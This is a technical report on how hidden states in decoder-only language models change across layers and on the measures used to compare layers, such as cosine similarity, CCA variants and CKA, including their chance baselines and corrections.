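# How the layers of a decoder-only language model encode different information: evidence from the correlation of hidden states and from probing

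## Hidden states, layers, and why neighbouring layers resemble each other

A decoder-only language model represents each input token as a vector and revises that vector at every layer. The successive versions are partly correlated. Versions one layer apart point in nearly the same direction, while versions thirty layers apart can have little in common.

GPT, Llama and Qwen models are decoder-only language models. Given some text, such a model assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. To compute these probabilities, each layer produces a vector of thousands of unlabelled numbers for every token. Comparing these vectors across layers is one of the easier ways to study them, since it requires only a model and some text. People tend to draw stronger conclusions from the comparison than it supports, for reasons that lie in how the model builds its vectors.

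### One token's path through the model

In *Do Transformers Use their Depth Adaptively?*, Curth, Lawrence and colleagues (2026) gave language models short family stories to complete. One story introduces Michael, his son John and John's sister Elizabeth, and breaks off after "Elizabeth is Michael's", where the right continuation is "daughter".

The model first looks up a vector for each token in a table, the embedding. The last token of the story is "'s", and at this point its vector is the same as it would be in any other text (though some models add a term for its position), so it contains no information about families. The vectors then pass through the layers, each of which has two steps. The attention step computes a weighted mixture of information from only the current and earlier positions and adds the result to the current position's vector. The feed-forward step runs each position's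 vector separately through a small neural network and adds that result too. Facts about John and Elizabeth can therefore reach the "'s" only through attention.

After the last layer, the model rescales the vector, multiplies it by a matrix with one row for every token in the vocabulary, and converts the scores into probabilities. Curth and colleagues also applied this output step early, to the vectors at intermediate layers. In every model they tried, the probability of family words became very high around two-thirds of the way through the layers.

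A *hidden state* is the vector that a model holds for one token position after a given layer. In *Emergence of a High-Dimensional Abstraction Phase in Language Transformers*, Cheng, Doimo and colleagues (2024) studied five decoder-only models, each with 32 layers and hidden states of 4,096 numbers. They kept only the last token's hidden states from each sequence, because no earlier position has access to the whole sequence. In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) use the term *residual stream* for the sum of the embedding and all the layer outputs so far. A hidden state is the value of this sum after a given layer.

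Much of the older evidence about layers comes from BERT rather than from decoder-only models. *BERT* (2018), the paper that introduced it, describes its architecture as nearly identical to that of the original GPT apart from the attention mask. In BERT, every position can attend to the words on its right as well as its left. This rules out ordinary next-word prediction as a training task, because the next word would already be in the input. Instead, the training procedure selects 15% of the tokens at random, replaces 80% of those with a mask symbol and 10% with random tokens, and leaves the other 10% unchanged. The model is trained to predict the original tokens.

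This difference could well change what the layers hold. A decoder's vector for "sister" has to help predict the words that follow without access to them, whereas BERT sees the whole sentence and has no reason to make its vector predict the next word. Some experimental evidence suggests that the training task affects even the lowest layers. *A Causal Language Modeling Detour Improves Encoder Continued Pretraining* (2026) describes encoders, BERT's type of model, that spent part of their training on next-token prediction. Their lowest layers differed from those of encoders trained only on masking by far more than a change of random seed would explain. Freezing layers 0 to 7 during that phase lowered the score on downstream tasks from 61.6% to 59.3% and left the model statistically indistinguishable from one trained only on masking. A finding about BERT's layers is therefore a reasonable hypothesis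 about Llama's, but it still needs to be tested on Llama.

### How small updates keep neighbours alike

The additions are what tie neighbouring hidden states together. In symbols,

h(l+1) = h(l) + u(l)

where h(l) is the hidden state after layer l, and u(l) is the update: the attention output plus the feed-forward output of the next layer. A layer has no way to hand on a fresh vector. It can only add to the old one, so unless the update is long compared with the vector it joins, the sum will point roughly where the old vector pointed.

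Much of the resemblance between neighbouring layers comes from what each layer carries over from the one before. Resemblance is usually measured by cosine similarity, which is 1 for two vectors in the same direction, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for opposite ones. *Deja Vu* (2023) reports that in the OPT models, the cosine between a hidden state before and after a step is close to 1, while the cosine between the hidden state and the update is close to 0. Both can be true because the update is much shorter than the hidden state. *Your Transformer is Secretly Linear* (Razzhigaev, Mikhalchuk and colleagues, 2024) found that a linear map relates successive layers almost perfectly, with a score of 0.99 out of 1, and that removing the carried-over part made the fit worse.

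The additions also keep the layers in roughly the same coordinate system. In *Tracing Representation Progression*, Jiang, Zhou and Zhu (2024) argue that residual connections make it unlikely that one layer's vectors are a rotated copy of another's, so it makes sense to compare the raw vectors. Their evidence comes mostly from vision transformers. For language, Fernando and Guitchounts (2025), in *Transformer Dynamics*, correlated each of the 4,096 numbers in Llama 3.1 8B's residual stream with its own value half a layer later, across 1,000 samples of text. The correlations were above 0.8 even in the earliest layers.

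If every update is at right angles to everything already in the stream and 0.3 times as long as the current vector, the resemblance fades by a constant factor per layer. When the starting vector has length 1, the next has length √(1 + 0.3²) = 1.044 by Pythagoras, and the cosine between the two is 1/1.044, or 0.96. Each later layer lengthens the vector by the same factor, so after k layers the cosine with the starting vector is 1/1.044^k.

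| Layers apart | Length of the vector | Cosine with the starting vector | Starting vector's share of the squared length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.04 | 0.96 | 92% |
| 10 | 1.54 | 0.65 | 42% |
| 31 | 3.80 | 0.26 | 7% |

The first and last layers of a 32-layer model are 31 steps apart. A cosine of 0.96 between neighbouring layers suggests almost no change, but over 31 steps it compounds to 0.26. The starting vector is still whole within the sum, but makes up a smaller share of it.

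Real models show the same general pattern. *OrthoRank* (2025) reports that, for all tokens except a special one at the start of the text, the hidden states of Llama-2-13B and Mistral-7B have high cosine similarity between adjacent layers and low cosine similarity between the final layer and the early layers. But the arithmetic above is idealised, and real updates depart from it in size, direction and independence from one another.

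The size of a layer's update affects how closely its output resembles its input. *Uncovering hidden geometry in Transformers via disentangling position and context* (2023) reports an experiment in which GPT-2 processed strings of random tokens. The first layer made the vectors about 10.9 times longer, and the embedding had a cosine near 0 with every later layer. The formula gives a similar cosine, about 0.09 (1/10.9), for a single perpendicular update that lengthens the vector this much. *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* (Csordás, Manning and Potts, 2025) measured the size of the updates in Llama 3.1 70B relative to the residual stream. The ratio held fairly steady through the first half of the network, dropped sharply around the middle and rose again in the last few layers. *Residual Stream Analysis with Multi-Layer SAEs* (Lawson, Farnik and colleagues, 2024) found that adjacent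 layers of the Pythia models resemble each other more closely in larger models.

Neighbouring layers would resemble each other to some extent even without training. Most current decoders normalise a copy of the vector before each step rather than the stream itself, so the stream grows with depth, as *A Conditional No-Hair Theorem for Transformers* (2026) points out. Csordás and colleagues note that in an untrained model, attention outputs can be expected to have the same length at every depth, as can feed-forward outputs. If those outputs are also roughly perpendicular, and the embedding is small enough to ignore, the stream's length after l layers is proportional to √l and the cosine between neighbours is √(l/(l+1)). That is 0.71 between layers 1 and 2 and 0.98 between layers 30 and 31. Training can change these lengths, but high similarity between late neighbours doesn't by itself need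 to be explained by what the layers have learned.

In Llama 3.1 70B, the first layer's update was nearly perpendicular to the stream, as in the idealisation. The cosine between update and stream was then mostly positive for a stretch of layers, mostly negative for the rest of the first half, and positive again from the middle onwards. Csordás and colleagues interpret a negative cosine as erasing something in the stream and a positive one as strengthening it. They caution that if a layer also writes something new while erasing or strengthening old material, the new part won't show up in the cosine.

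The updates from different layers also depend on each other. Elhage and colleagues hold that information, once added, persists unless a later layer deletes it. *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026) states that the additive structure ensures preservation, which is too strong. In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) compared the updates of different layers over about 100,000 tokens. In five of seven model families, the updates of adjacent layers partly cancelled, with an average cosine of about −0.2. Updates from layers further apart were mostly perpendicular or mildly aligned. The cancellation emerged during training, and GPT-2 and the Phi models never showed it.

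When successive updates partly undo each other, the hidden states become slightly more alike. In the worked example, giving successive updates a cosine of −0.2, with both still perpendicular to the starting vector, raises the similarity across two layers from 0.92 to 0.93.

### Different vectors, different information, different work

Two layers can differ in their vectors, in the information they hold, and in the work they do, and people who compare layers often confuse these differences. Cosine similarity, or a more elaborate score such as CKA, can compare the geometry of the vectors. The information is what someone could find out about the text from the hidden states. The work is what a layer's update contributes to later layers and to the prediction.

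*Layer-Informed Fine-Tuning via Three-Stage Functional Segmentation of LLMs* (2026) treats very high similarity between adjacent layers as a sign that the later one adds little new information and is highly redundant. It labels layers with similarities above 95% "idle". This inference doesn't follow, because a layer can add a perpendicular vector a third as long as the stream and still leave a cosine of 0.95. In 4,096 dimensions, a vector of that size can easily encode new information, such as "daughter". Cheng and colleagues are more careful, saying that if the arrangement of nearest neighbours defines meaning, then layers with similar arrangements perform similar functions. But that condition is an assumption that can't be tested with their similarity scores.

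A low cosine doesn't show that two hidden states hold different information, either. Flipping the sign of every number in a hidden state gives a vector whose cosine with the original is −1, but anyone who knows about the flip can recover everything. In the less artificial example of the perpendicular updates, the cosine falls to 0.26 even though the sum still includes the whole starting vector.

*Write Back the Δ* (Ye, Hu and colleagues, 2026) gives an idea of how useful the difference between two hidden states can be. In Gemma3-1B, a small Google model, adjacent states are highly similar and the changes accumulate with depth. The researchers fed vectors from layer 11 back into layer 4 and measured perplexity, which is lower when the model predicts text better. Perplexity was 30.77 without feedback, 29.70 when they fed back the whole layer-11 vector, and 29.21 when they fed back only the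 difference between the two layers' vectors. Feeding layer 4 its own vector made things slightly worse, at 31.11. The difference was also the best of these options in the three other models they tested. So the intervening layers had added something that layer 4 could use and did not already have in usable form. However, these layers are seven apart, so the result is not direct evidence about immediate neighbours.

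A layer that moves the vector relatively little can also matter to the model's output. Csordás and colleagues skipped one layer at a time in the second half of Llama 3.1 70B, where the updates are relatively short. Skipping a layer had little effect on what the later layers computed, but it affected the output probabilities as much as skipping an earlier layer did.

The strict sense of "information" is almost useless here. A layer computes its hidden states for the whole text from those of the layer below, by a fixed function, so across all positions they can't contain any information about the text that the layer below lacked. For example, the embeddings of the family story already determine that Elizabeth is Michael's daughter. A single position can gain information, because attention brings it in from earlier tokens. For the text as a whole, the ease of extracting the information changes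 with depth.

In this report, a property of the text is therefore *encoded* in a layer if a probe can predict it from that layer's hidden states. A probe is a small classifier that researchers train on the hidden states without changing the model. Whether a property counts as encoded depends on the probe, since a more powerful classifier may extract what a simple one misses. A property can also count as encoded even if the model does not use it.

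## How similarity between two layers is measured

To compare layers, a researcher runs the same texts through the model and, for each layer, stacks the hidden states into a matrix with one row per text and one column per dimension. For 2,048 texts and Llama 3.1 8B, that gives 32 matrices of 2,048 rows and 4,096 columns. Each text must have the same row in every matrix, or the comparison is meaningless. A similarity measure turns two of these matrices into a single number. The numbers for all pairs of layers fill a grid, here 32 by 32, which papers usually print as a heatmap. *SVCCA* (Raghu, Gilmer and colleagues, 2017) printed early grids of this kind for image classifiers, comparing the layers of a half-trained network with those of the finished one.

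*Similarity of Neural Network Models* (Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues, 2023) lists more than thirty measures, grouped by how they work, and reports the *invariances* of each one, which are the changes to a layer's vectors that leave the score unchanged. These are the most useful thing to know about a measure, because two layers can get a perfect score and still differ by any of those changes.

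### Which tokens go into the matrix

Each token in a text has its own hidden state, so researchers must choose which ones to use. Wolfram and Schein (2025), in *Layers at Similar Depths Generate Similar Activations Across LLM Architectures*, used the last token of each text, as Cheng and colleagues did. The hidden state at this position can draw on the whole text, but it is also used to predict the next token, so it can depend heavily on how the text ends. For example, Wolfram and Schein searched for the texts whose vectors at layer 10 of Llama 3.1 8B were most similar to that of an article about an ice-climbing series. The matches had little to do with climbing, but many ended by inviting the reader to follow someone on Twitter.

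Keeping every token gives far more rows. In *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019) did this with translation models and got 75,804 rows from 3,000 sentences. But the rows are not independent, and common tokens recur many times. A high score could mainly reflect that both layers place copies of the same token, such as commas, close together.

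Another option is to average the hidden states of each text. *Insights on representational similarity in neural networks with canonical correlation* (Morcos, Raghu and Bengio, 2018) does the equivalent for image networks, averaging over all positions in the image. Averaging can hide changes. If a layer moves two tokens' vectors equally far in opposite directions, the mean stays the same.

### Cosine similarity

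The measures disagree even in a toy example with four inputs and two dimensions. Layer A places the inputs at (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1). Layer B is A rotated by 90 degrees, which puts the same inputs at (0, 1), (0, −1), (−1, 0) and (1, 0). Layer C is A with the first coordinate tripled, which puts them at (3, 0), (−3, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1).

For one input with vectors a and b at the two layers, the cosine similarity is

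cos(a, b) = a·b / (|a| |b|)

and the score for the pair of layers is the average over all inputs. Each vector in B is at right angles to its counterpart in A, so the cosine between these layers is 0. Each vector in C points the same way as its counterpart in A, so that cosine is 1. The perfect score for C is partly luck, since all four points lie on the axes. An input at (1, 1) would have moved to (3, 1), with a cosine of 0.89.

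Under this measure, "partly correlated" means that the vectors have turned by less than a right angle on average. An average cosine of 0.5 could mean that every vector turned by 60 degrees, or that half of them kept their direction while the other half turned by 90 degrees.

The score also depends on where the origin is. Adding (10, 0) to every vector in both A and B raises their cosine from 0 to 0.995, although the points in each layer are arranged as before. Jiang and colleagues avoid this by subtracting each layer's mean vector before computing the cosines. Skipping this step can produce much higher similarities for the same model.

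### CCA, SVCCA and PWCCA

Canonical correlation analysis (CCA) gives each layer its own choice of axes. It takes a weighted sum of the columns of one matrix, which yields one number per input, and a weighted sum of the columns of the other. It picks the weights that make these two lists of numbers correlate as strongly as possible. This correlation is ρ₁. The procedure then looks for the next best pair of weighted sums, which must be uncorrelated with those already found, and continues until it runs out of dimensions in the narrower layer. With p correlations in all, the usual score is their mean:

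CCA = (ρ₁ + ρ₂ + … + ρₚ) / p

Some papers average the squares instead, which gives lower numbers.

In the toy example, B's second column is the same as A's first, and B's first column is A's second with the sign flipped, so both correlations and the score are 1. The score for A and C is also 1, because tripling a list of numbers doesn't change its correlation with anything.

More generally, CCA stays the same under any invertible linear map of either layer, meaning any combination of turning, stretching and shearing that another matrix could undo. Raghu and colleagues wanted this property because a network typically multiplies a layer's output by a matrix before using it, so different weights in that matrix could compensate for the change. Likewise, if a linear probe can predict a property of the text from layer A, a probe with adjusted weights can predict it equally well from B or C.

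Two layers can have a mean CCA of 0.5 either because half of their directions are perfectly correlated and the rest are uncorrelated, or because all of their directions are moderately correlated.

Plain CCA also gives every direction equal weight, however little the inputs vary along it. Raghu and colleagues considered many of the low-variance directions to be noise. In one of their image classifiers, keeping 25 well-chosen directions of a 512-dimensional layer gave nearly the same accuracy as keeping them all. Their method, SVCCA, uses singular value decomposition to find each layer's directions of greatest variance and keeps just enough of them to account for 99% of the variance. It then runs CCA on those directions and takes the mean of the correlations. In layer C, the first axis has 90% of the variance and the second has 10%, so SVCCA keeps both. If the first axis were ten times as long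 as the second instead of three times, it would account for just over 99% of the variance, and SVCCA would drop the second. The similarity to A would still be 1, because the mean covers only as many directions as the smaller layer has after this reduction.

Morcos and colleagues replaced the hard cut-off with weights. In projection-weighted CCA, or PWCCA,

PWCCA = Σ αᵢρᵢ / Σ αᵢ, with αᵢ = Σⱼ |⟨hᵢ, zⱼ⟩|

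where hᵢ is the weighted sum that gave the i-th correlation and zⱼ is the j-th column of one of the layers. A direction counts for more if it accounts for more of that layer's original columns. To test this, they built pairs of artificial layers with some shared structure and varying amounts of unrelated noise. As the noise grew, the plain mean increasingly underestimated what the layers shared. SVCCA did better, and PWCCA held up best.

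The weights in PWCCA come from only one of the two layers, so swapping the layers in the formula can change the result. Rotating the hidden states of the layer that supplies the weights can also change it, because the formula sums absolute values column by column. The weights make no difference in the toy example, where the correlations are all 1 and so any weighted average of them is also 1.

### CKA

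Kornblith and colleagues objected to CCA on two grounds. First, CCA is unaffected by stretching, so it ignores the size of each direction and can't reflect that networks trained from different random starting points develop similar high-variance directions. Second, they proved that a measure invariant to all invertible linear maps gives the same score to practically any pair of layers when the layers have at least as many dimensions as there are inputs. With the 2,048 texts and 4,096 dimensions in the set-up at the start of this section, plain CCA would therefore give every pair of layers in the grid a score of 1.

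Their alternative, centred kernel alignment (CKA), compares how the two layers arrange the inputs relative to one another. After subtracting each column's mean, it computes the dot product between every pair of inputs, separately for each layer. For layers A and C, this gives two tables:

```
      Layer A                 Layer C
 1   -1    0    0        9   -9    0    0
-1    1    0    0       -9    9    0    0
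 0    0    1   -1        0    0    1   -1
 0    0   -1    1        0    0   -1    1
```

CKA is the cosine between the two tables, treating each as one long vector of 16 numbers. Multiplying matching entries and adding up gives 4 × 9 + 4 × 1 = 40. The squares of A's entries add up to 8, and those of C's to 4 × 81 + 4 = 328. So

CKA = 40 / √(8 × 328) = 40 / 51.2 = 0.78

Rotating a layer's hidden states leaves the dot products between them unchanged. If layer B is a rotated copy of layer A, both have the same table of dot products, so the CKA between them is 1.

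When the columns of X and Y have mean zero, the same number comes from

CKA = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ ‖YᵀY‖)

where X and Y are the layers' matrices and ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of squared entries. This version is much cheaper when there are more inputs than dimensions. Strictly, it is *linear* CKA. Other versions replace the dot product with a different measure of closeness, most often the RBF kernel, which falls off with distance. Linear CKA was not new as a formula, either. Kornblith and colleagues point out that it is equivalent to the RV coefficient, which statisticians have had since 1976.

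They also show that linear CKA works like CCA with each direction weighted by its variance. Layers A and C have the same two directions, so their CCA score is perfect. But the two directions have equal variance in A, while in C one has nine times the variance of the other, so their CKA score is below 1.

CCA and CKA scores are easy to misread. If each layer had only one dimension, mean CCA would be the absolute value of the ordinary correlation and CKA would be its square, so a correlation of 0.7 would give 0.7 under CCA and 0.49 under CKA. A layer can also lose much of the information in another layer and still have a high CKA with it. Suppose a layer D kept only A's first coordinate, so that the last two inputs were both at zero. D would lose half of A's variance and any distinction between those two inputs, but its CKA with A would still be 0.71.

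Kornblith and colleagues tested the measures on ten image classifiers trained from different random starting points. For each layer of one network, they identified the most similar layer of another and checked whether it was at the same position. It was 99.3% of the time with linear CKA, but only between 1.4% and 15.1% of the time with the CCA variants, including SVCCA and PWCCA.

That large difference did not carry over to transformers. The researchers repeated the test on the encoders of ten translation models, taking representations at several points in each step. Right after the residual addition, the closest equivalent of a hidden state, linear CKA was right 73.6% of the time, mean CCA 90.9%, CCA with squared correlations 95.2%, and CKA with a well-chosen RBF kernel 98.1%. So the case for linear CKA over CCA is weaker for language models than the image results suggest, at least when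 there are plenty of tokens. *Representation Potentials of Foundation Models for Multimodal Alignment* (2025) still counts CKA among the most widely used measures for comparing networks.

### Distances and neighbours

CKA is one of several measures that compare tables of pairwise relations between inputs. Representational similarity analysis (RSA), which comes from neuroscience, is a general method for building such measures. The researcher picks one function to compare inputs within a layer and another to compare the resulting tables. In the original version, both are correlations, and the one between tables uses only the rank order of the entries. If the tables are compared by correlation, the final score ranges from −1 to 1; other functions can give a different range.

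The choice of functions can change the RSA result a great deal. With cosine similarity within layers, A and C have identical tables, so RSA gives 1. With straight-line distance and a rank correlation, RSA gives 0. In A, the two pairs of opposite points are the furthest apart. In C, one of those pairs is still the furthest apart but the other is the closest, and the effects on the correlation cancel exactly. Calling two layers "partly correlated" under RSA therefore means very little unless the paper specifies the functions it used.

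Neighbour overlap discards even more of the geometry. For each input, it finds the k most similar other inputs at each layer and counts how many appear on both lists:

overlap = (1 / kn) Σᵢ |N_A(i) ∩ N_B(i)|

where N_A(i) is the set of input i's k nearest neighbours in layer A. Wolfram and Schein used k = 10 with 2,048 texts. For the ice-climbing article, layer 10 of Llama 3.1 8B and layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B agreed on seven neighbours out of ten, giving 0.7 for that one text. Layers 10 and 30 of Llama agreed on none. Some papers divide by the number of texts on either list instead, and then seven shared neighbours give 7/13, or 0.54.

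An overlap of 0.3 means that the layers agree on three neighbours out of ten, on average. The score is strictly local, so two layers could arrange their clusters of texts in completely different ways and still score 1 if every text kept its closest neighbours. Wolfram and Schein claim only that the score can reveal properties that some layers share and others don't, not that it is the correct measure of similarity.

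In the toy example with k = 2 and straight-line distance, the neighbours of each point in A are the two points on the other axis. This is still true of the points at (3, 0) and (−3, 0) after stretching. But the points at (0, 1) and (0, −1) are now closer to each other than to any other point, so each keeps only one of its two old neighbours. The overlap is (1 + 1 + 0.5 + 0.5)/4 = 0.75. If we used cosine similarity instead of distance, the overlap would be 1.

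| Measure | Range | A and B (turned) | A and C (stretched) | Changes to either layer that never alter the score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine, without centring | −1 to 1 | 0 | 1 | changing the length of any vector |
| Mean CCA | 0 to 1 | 1 | 1 | any invertible linear map, shifting all points |
| SVCCA | 0 to 1 | 1 | 1 | turning, uniform scaling, shifting |
| PWCCA | 0 to 1 | 1 | 1 | uniform scaling, shifting |
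| Linear CKA | 0 to 1 | 1 | 0.78 | turning, uniform scaling, shifting |
| RSA (distances, rank correlation) | −1 to 1 | 1 | 0 | turning, uniform scaling, shifting |
| Neighbour overlap (distances, k = 2) | 0 to 1 | 1 | 0.75 | turning, uniform scaling, shifting |

Apart from PWCCA, these measures give the same result whichever layer comes first, so they cannot show which layer has lost information that the other still has. Linear regression can show this. Layer D keeps only A's first coordinate, so A predicts D perfectly, but D accounts for only half of the variance in A. CCA gives this pair a score of 1, which does not reveal the loss.

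*Information imbalance*, which Cheng and colleagues used, does something similar with neighbours and without assuming a linear relation. It takes each input's nearest neighbour in layer A and looks up that neighbour's rank in layer B, where rank 1 is the closest:

Δ(A→B) = (2/n) × (average rank in B of the nearest neighbour in A)

If the nearest neighbours in A are also the nearest in B, the result is 2/n, which is close to 0. If they are no closer in B than randomly chosen inputs, the average rank is about n/2 and the result is about 1. Unlike with the other measures, a low result therefore means that A predicts B well. Only the order of the distances matters, so rotating, shifting or uniformly scaling either layer does not change the result.

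Suppose one layer spreads 1,000 texts at random over a square, with topic along one side and length along the other, and another layer keeps only the topic. Two texts that are close in the square must have similar topics. A text's nearest neighbour in the square is, on average, about its 20th nearest by topic, which gives an imbalance of about 0.04. The text closest to it in topic could have any length, so that text ranks around 280th in the square on average, and the imbalance in this direction is about 0.56. The square therefore predicts the topic layer much better than the reverse. Two layers can be "partly correlated" because one layer's arrangement largely contains the other's.

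Despite its name, information imbalance compares neighbours rather than information in the strict sense, for which the standard measure is mutual information. Kornblith and colleagues considered mutual information but decided it wasn't useful for comparing layers, because if a network's layers are all invertible, any two of them have the same mutual information, however differently they arrange the inputs.

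### Does plain cosine similarity track CKA?

The toy layers A and B have low cosine similarity but high CKA, because one is a rotated copy of the other. If rotations like this were common in real transformers, low cosine similarity between distant layers would be hard to interpret. Jiang and colleagues argue that residual connections make such rotations unlikely.

Their main evidence comes from DeiT-S, a small vision transformer they trained on the image datasets CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. They compared every layer with the last one and found that average cosine similarity and CKA followed the same trend. Rotation changes cosine similarity but not CKA, so they conclude that there was little or no rotation between the layers.

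They also trained nine-layer networks without attention to recognise handwritten digits. Without residual connections, CKA matched neither the cosine similarity nor the accuracy from applying the final classifier to each layer. When the networks had them, CKA matched the accuracy. This supports the proposed mechanism, though the networks were very small and the task was easy.

The argument seems convincing for neighbouring layers, and it fits the strong half-layer correlations that Fernando and Guitchounts found in Llama 3.1 8B. It is less convincing for distant layers, because small rotations can add up. Suppose that each layer adds a vector 0.3 times as long as the current one and at right angles to it, as in the earlier worked example, but that this vector is always the current one turned by 90 degrees. Starting from layer A, each step turns all the points by 16.7 degrees, so the cosine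 between neighbouring layers is 0.96. After five layers, the points have turned by 83 degrees and the cosine with the starting layer is 0.11, while CKA is still exactly 1. This happens even though the network has residual connections and makes only small updates.

Jiang and colleagues also argue from theory that the cosine with the last layer should rise steadily with depth, but their argument assumes that each vector moves in a straight line from the first layer to the last. Language models don't seem to behave this way. Patrawala and colleagues found that adjacent updates often partly cancel, while on a straight path they would all point in the same direction.

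Agreement between cosine and CKA is also indirect evidence about rotation, because the two can differ for other reasons, as layers A and C show. A more direct test would be to find the rotation that brings one layer as close as possible to the other (orthogonal Procrustes) and then recompute the cosines. Klabunde and colleagues call this *aligned cosine similarity*. For layers A and B, this alignment would raise the score from 0 to 1. If it barely raised the score for the early and late layers of a language model, something other than rotation would have to explain the low cosines between them. Jiang and colleagues compared cosine with CKA only on image models, so their claim is plausible for decoder-only language models but still needs this kind of test.

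## What can make a similarity score misleading

The *null baseline* of a similarity measure is the score it gives to unrelated vectors. With the 2,048 texts and 4,096 dimensions of the earlier set-up, linear CKA gives two unrelated sets of random vectors a score of about 0.67, so someone who reads 0 as "unrelated" would call them fairly similar. The null baseline differs between measures, and for some measures it also depends on the number of texts and dimensions compared.

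### The score for unrelated layers

CKA compares two tables of dot products, one for each layer. If every coordinate of every vector is an independent random number with mean 0 and variance 1, the dot product of an input's vector with itself is a sum of d squares, where d is the number of coordinates, so it is about d. The dot product of two different inputs' vectors is a sum of d terms with random signs, which mostly cancel and leave a number around √d in size. For d = 4,096, the diagonal entries of both tables are about 4,096, and the others are around 64 in size, with about half of them negative.

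When CKA multiplies the matching entries of the two tables, the n diagonal entries contribute d² each. The other products have random signs, because the layers are unrelated, and nearly cancel. The total is therefore about nd². Within one table, the squares add up to nd² on the diagonal and about n²d everywhere else. So

CKA ≈ nd² / (nd² + n²d) = d / (n + d)

and 4,096/6,144 is 0.67. Any vector has a large dot product with itself, and CKA counts this as agreement between the layers. Murphy, Zylberberg and Fyshe (2024), in *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks*, quote an approximation from statistics that gives practically the same value, d/(n + d + 1) for layers of equal width. To get the baseline below 0.05 at a width of 4,096, a researcher would need about 78,000 texts.

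Related layers also get inflated scores. In the same idealised setting, a true CKA of 0.25 comes out at 0.75 and a true CKA of 0.75 comes out at 0.92, so the differences between pairs of layers shrink to a third of their real size. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, prove an extreme version of this for random vectors that share a signal. With a fixed number of inputs, CKA approaches 1 as the vectors get wider, however weak the signal.

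Neighbour overlap has a much lower chance baseline than CKA. If layers A and B are unrelated, a text's k nearest neighbours in B are in effect a random draw from the other n − 1 texts. Each of its k nearest neighbours in A therefore has a k/(n − 1) chance of being among them, which is also the expected overlap. With Wolfram and Schein's settings of 10 neighbours and 2,048 texts, the expected overlap is 10/2,047, or about 0.005, regardless of the layers' width. An overlap of 0.3 would be about sixty times the chance level, while a CKA of 0.7 from matrices of the same size could be almost entirely due to chance.

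Gröger and colleagues also ran other measures on random data. RSA stayed near zero at every width, and SVCCA barely changed. PWCCA approached its maximum once there were as many dimensions as inputs. Mean CCA peaked at that point and then declined, presumably because the average included the surplus dimensions as zeros.

Real hidden states are less evenly spread than these random vectors, so the inflation is smaller. The derivation still works with the *participation ratio* in place of d. This effective number of dimensions is the square of the total variance divided by the sum of the squared variances along the principal components (the perpendicular directions in which the vectors vary most, in order). It is 4,096 if the variance is equal in all directions and 1 if a single direction has all the variance. With 2,048 texts, two unrelated layers that each had a participation ratio of 100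 would have a CKA of 0.05.

It is harder to say how far real models are from the worst case. Cheng and colleagues estimated that their models' hidden states have an intrinsic dimension on the order of ten. But intrinsic dimension counts directions along a possibly curved surface, and a curved surface can extend into many more directions of the full space, so the participation ratio may be much higher. The problem does persist in trained networks. When Gröger and colleagues compared vision transformers of different widths on the same 1,024 images, the correction that CKA needed rose with width (a correlation of 0.88).

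The baseline changes with depth, even though all the layers of one model have the same width, because the effective number of dimensions changes. In *Model Internal Sleuthing*, Li and Subramani (2025) counted how many principal components it takes to cover half of the variance in Llama 3.1 8B, and found 373 at the first layer, 240 at the middle one and 35 at the last. When a heatmap shows CKA drifting across the layers, the drift could partly be in the baseline.

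### The best of many pairs

Researchers who compare two models often don't know which layers correspond, so they score every pair and report the highest result. Two models with 32 layers each have 1,024 pairs. Even if all the scores are due to chance, the highest tends to rise with the number of pairs. For independent, normally distributed scores, the best of 4 is on average about one standard deviation above the mean, and the best of 1,024 is a little over three. Neighbouring layers have similar scores, which lowers the effective number of pairs, but the highest score still tends to be higher for deeper models. Gröger and colleagues simulated pairs of models whose layers were pure noise, and the best CKA was higher with 128 layers than with 2.

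The same thing can happen within a single model when a researcher picks the lowest of the 31 similarity scores between adjacent layers and calls that point a boundary between two stages of processing.

This effect should be small, though, with enough independent texts. For random vectors of the size in the first example, CKA scores for unrelated sets vary by only a few ten-thousandths, so picking the best of 1,024 would add only about 0.001 to a baseline of 0.67. The effect matters more when there are few texts, or when a few unusual texts dominate the dot products.

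### Correcting for chance

CKA's baseline comes entirely from the diagonals of the two tables, so *debiased CKA* sets the diagonals to zero, adjusts the centring to match, and then computes the cosine between the tables as before. Unrelated layers then score about 0, sometimes slightly below. Kornblith and colleagues proposed this in an updated version of their paper, but Murphy and colleagues point out that new papers kept using the ordinary version.

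Murphy and colleagues showed how much the bias in ordinary CKA matters by comparing brain recordings of people looking at pictures with the layers of two image classifiers that processed the same pictures. They then shuffled the recordings so that each was paired with the wrong picture. Ordinary CKA was only slightly higher in the correct order than in the shuffled one for brain scans (fMRI), and no different for magnetic recordings (MEG). In both orders, the scores rose from the classifiers' early layers to their late ones, so a plausible-looking trend across depth appeared even in data with no correspondence left. Debiased CKA was zero for the shuffled data. In the correct order, it showed a small similarity for fMRI and none for MEG.

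Debiasing works only for CKA. Gröger and colleagues propose a procedure that works for any measure, which they call null calibration:

1. Compute the score with the texts in the correct order.
2. Shuffle the rows of one layer's matrix, so that each text's vector in layer A is compared with some other text's vector in layer B, and compute the score again. Repeat this at least 200 times.
3. Sort all the scores, including the real one, and find the value that separates off the top 5%. With 200 shuffles, it is the 191st of the 201 scores. This is the threshold τ.
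4. Rescale the real score s so that the threshold becomes 0 and a perfect score stays at 1:

calibrated score = (s − τ) / (1 − τ), or 0 if s is below τ

A raw CKA of 0.80 with a threshold of 0.68 becomes (0.80 − 0.68)/(1 − 0.68), or about 0.38. A neighbour overlap of 0.30 with a threshold of 0.006 only drops to 0.296. The p-value is the share of the 201 scores that are at least as high as the real one. It can't be lower than 1/201 because the real score is one of the 201.

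If the reported score is the highest of many pairs of layers, the shuffled runs must also select the highest score. Each shuffle applies the same new order to all the layers of one model, and the researcher records the highest score in the grid. Calibrating each pair separately and then picking the highest still leaves the result somewhat inflated. With 200 shuffles, linear CKA took 20 milliseconds per pair of layers on an old graphics card, so the 496 pairs in a 32-layer model would take about ten seconds.

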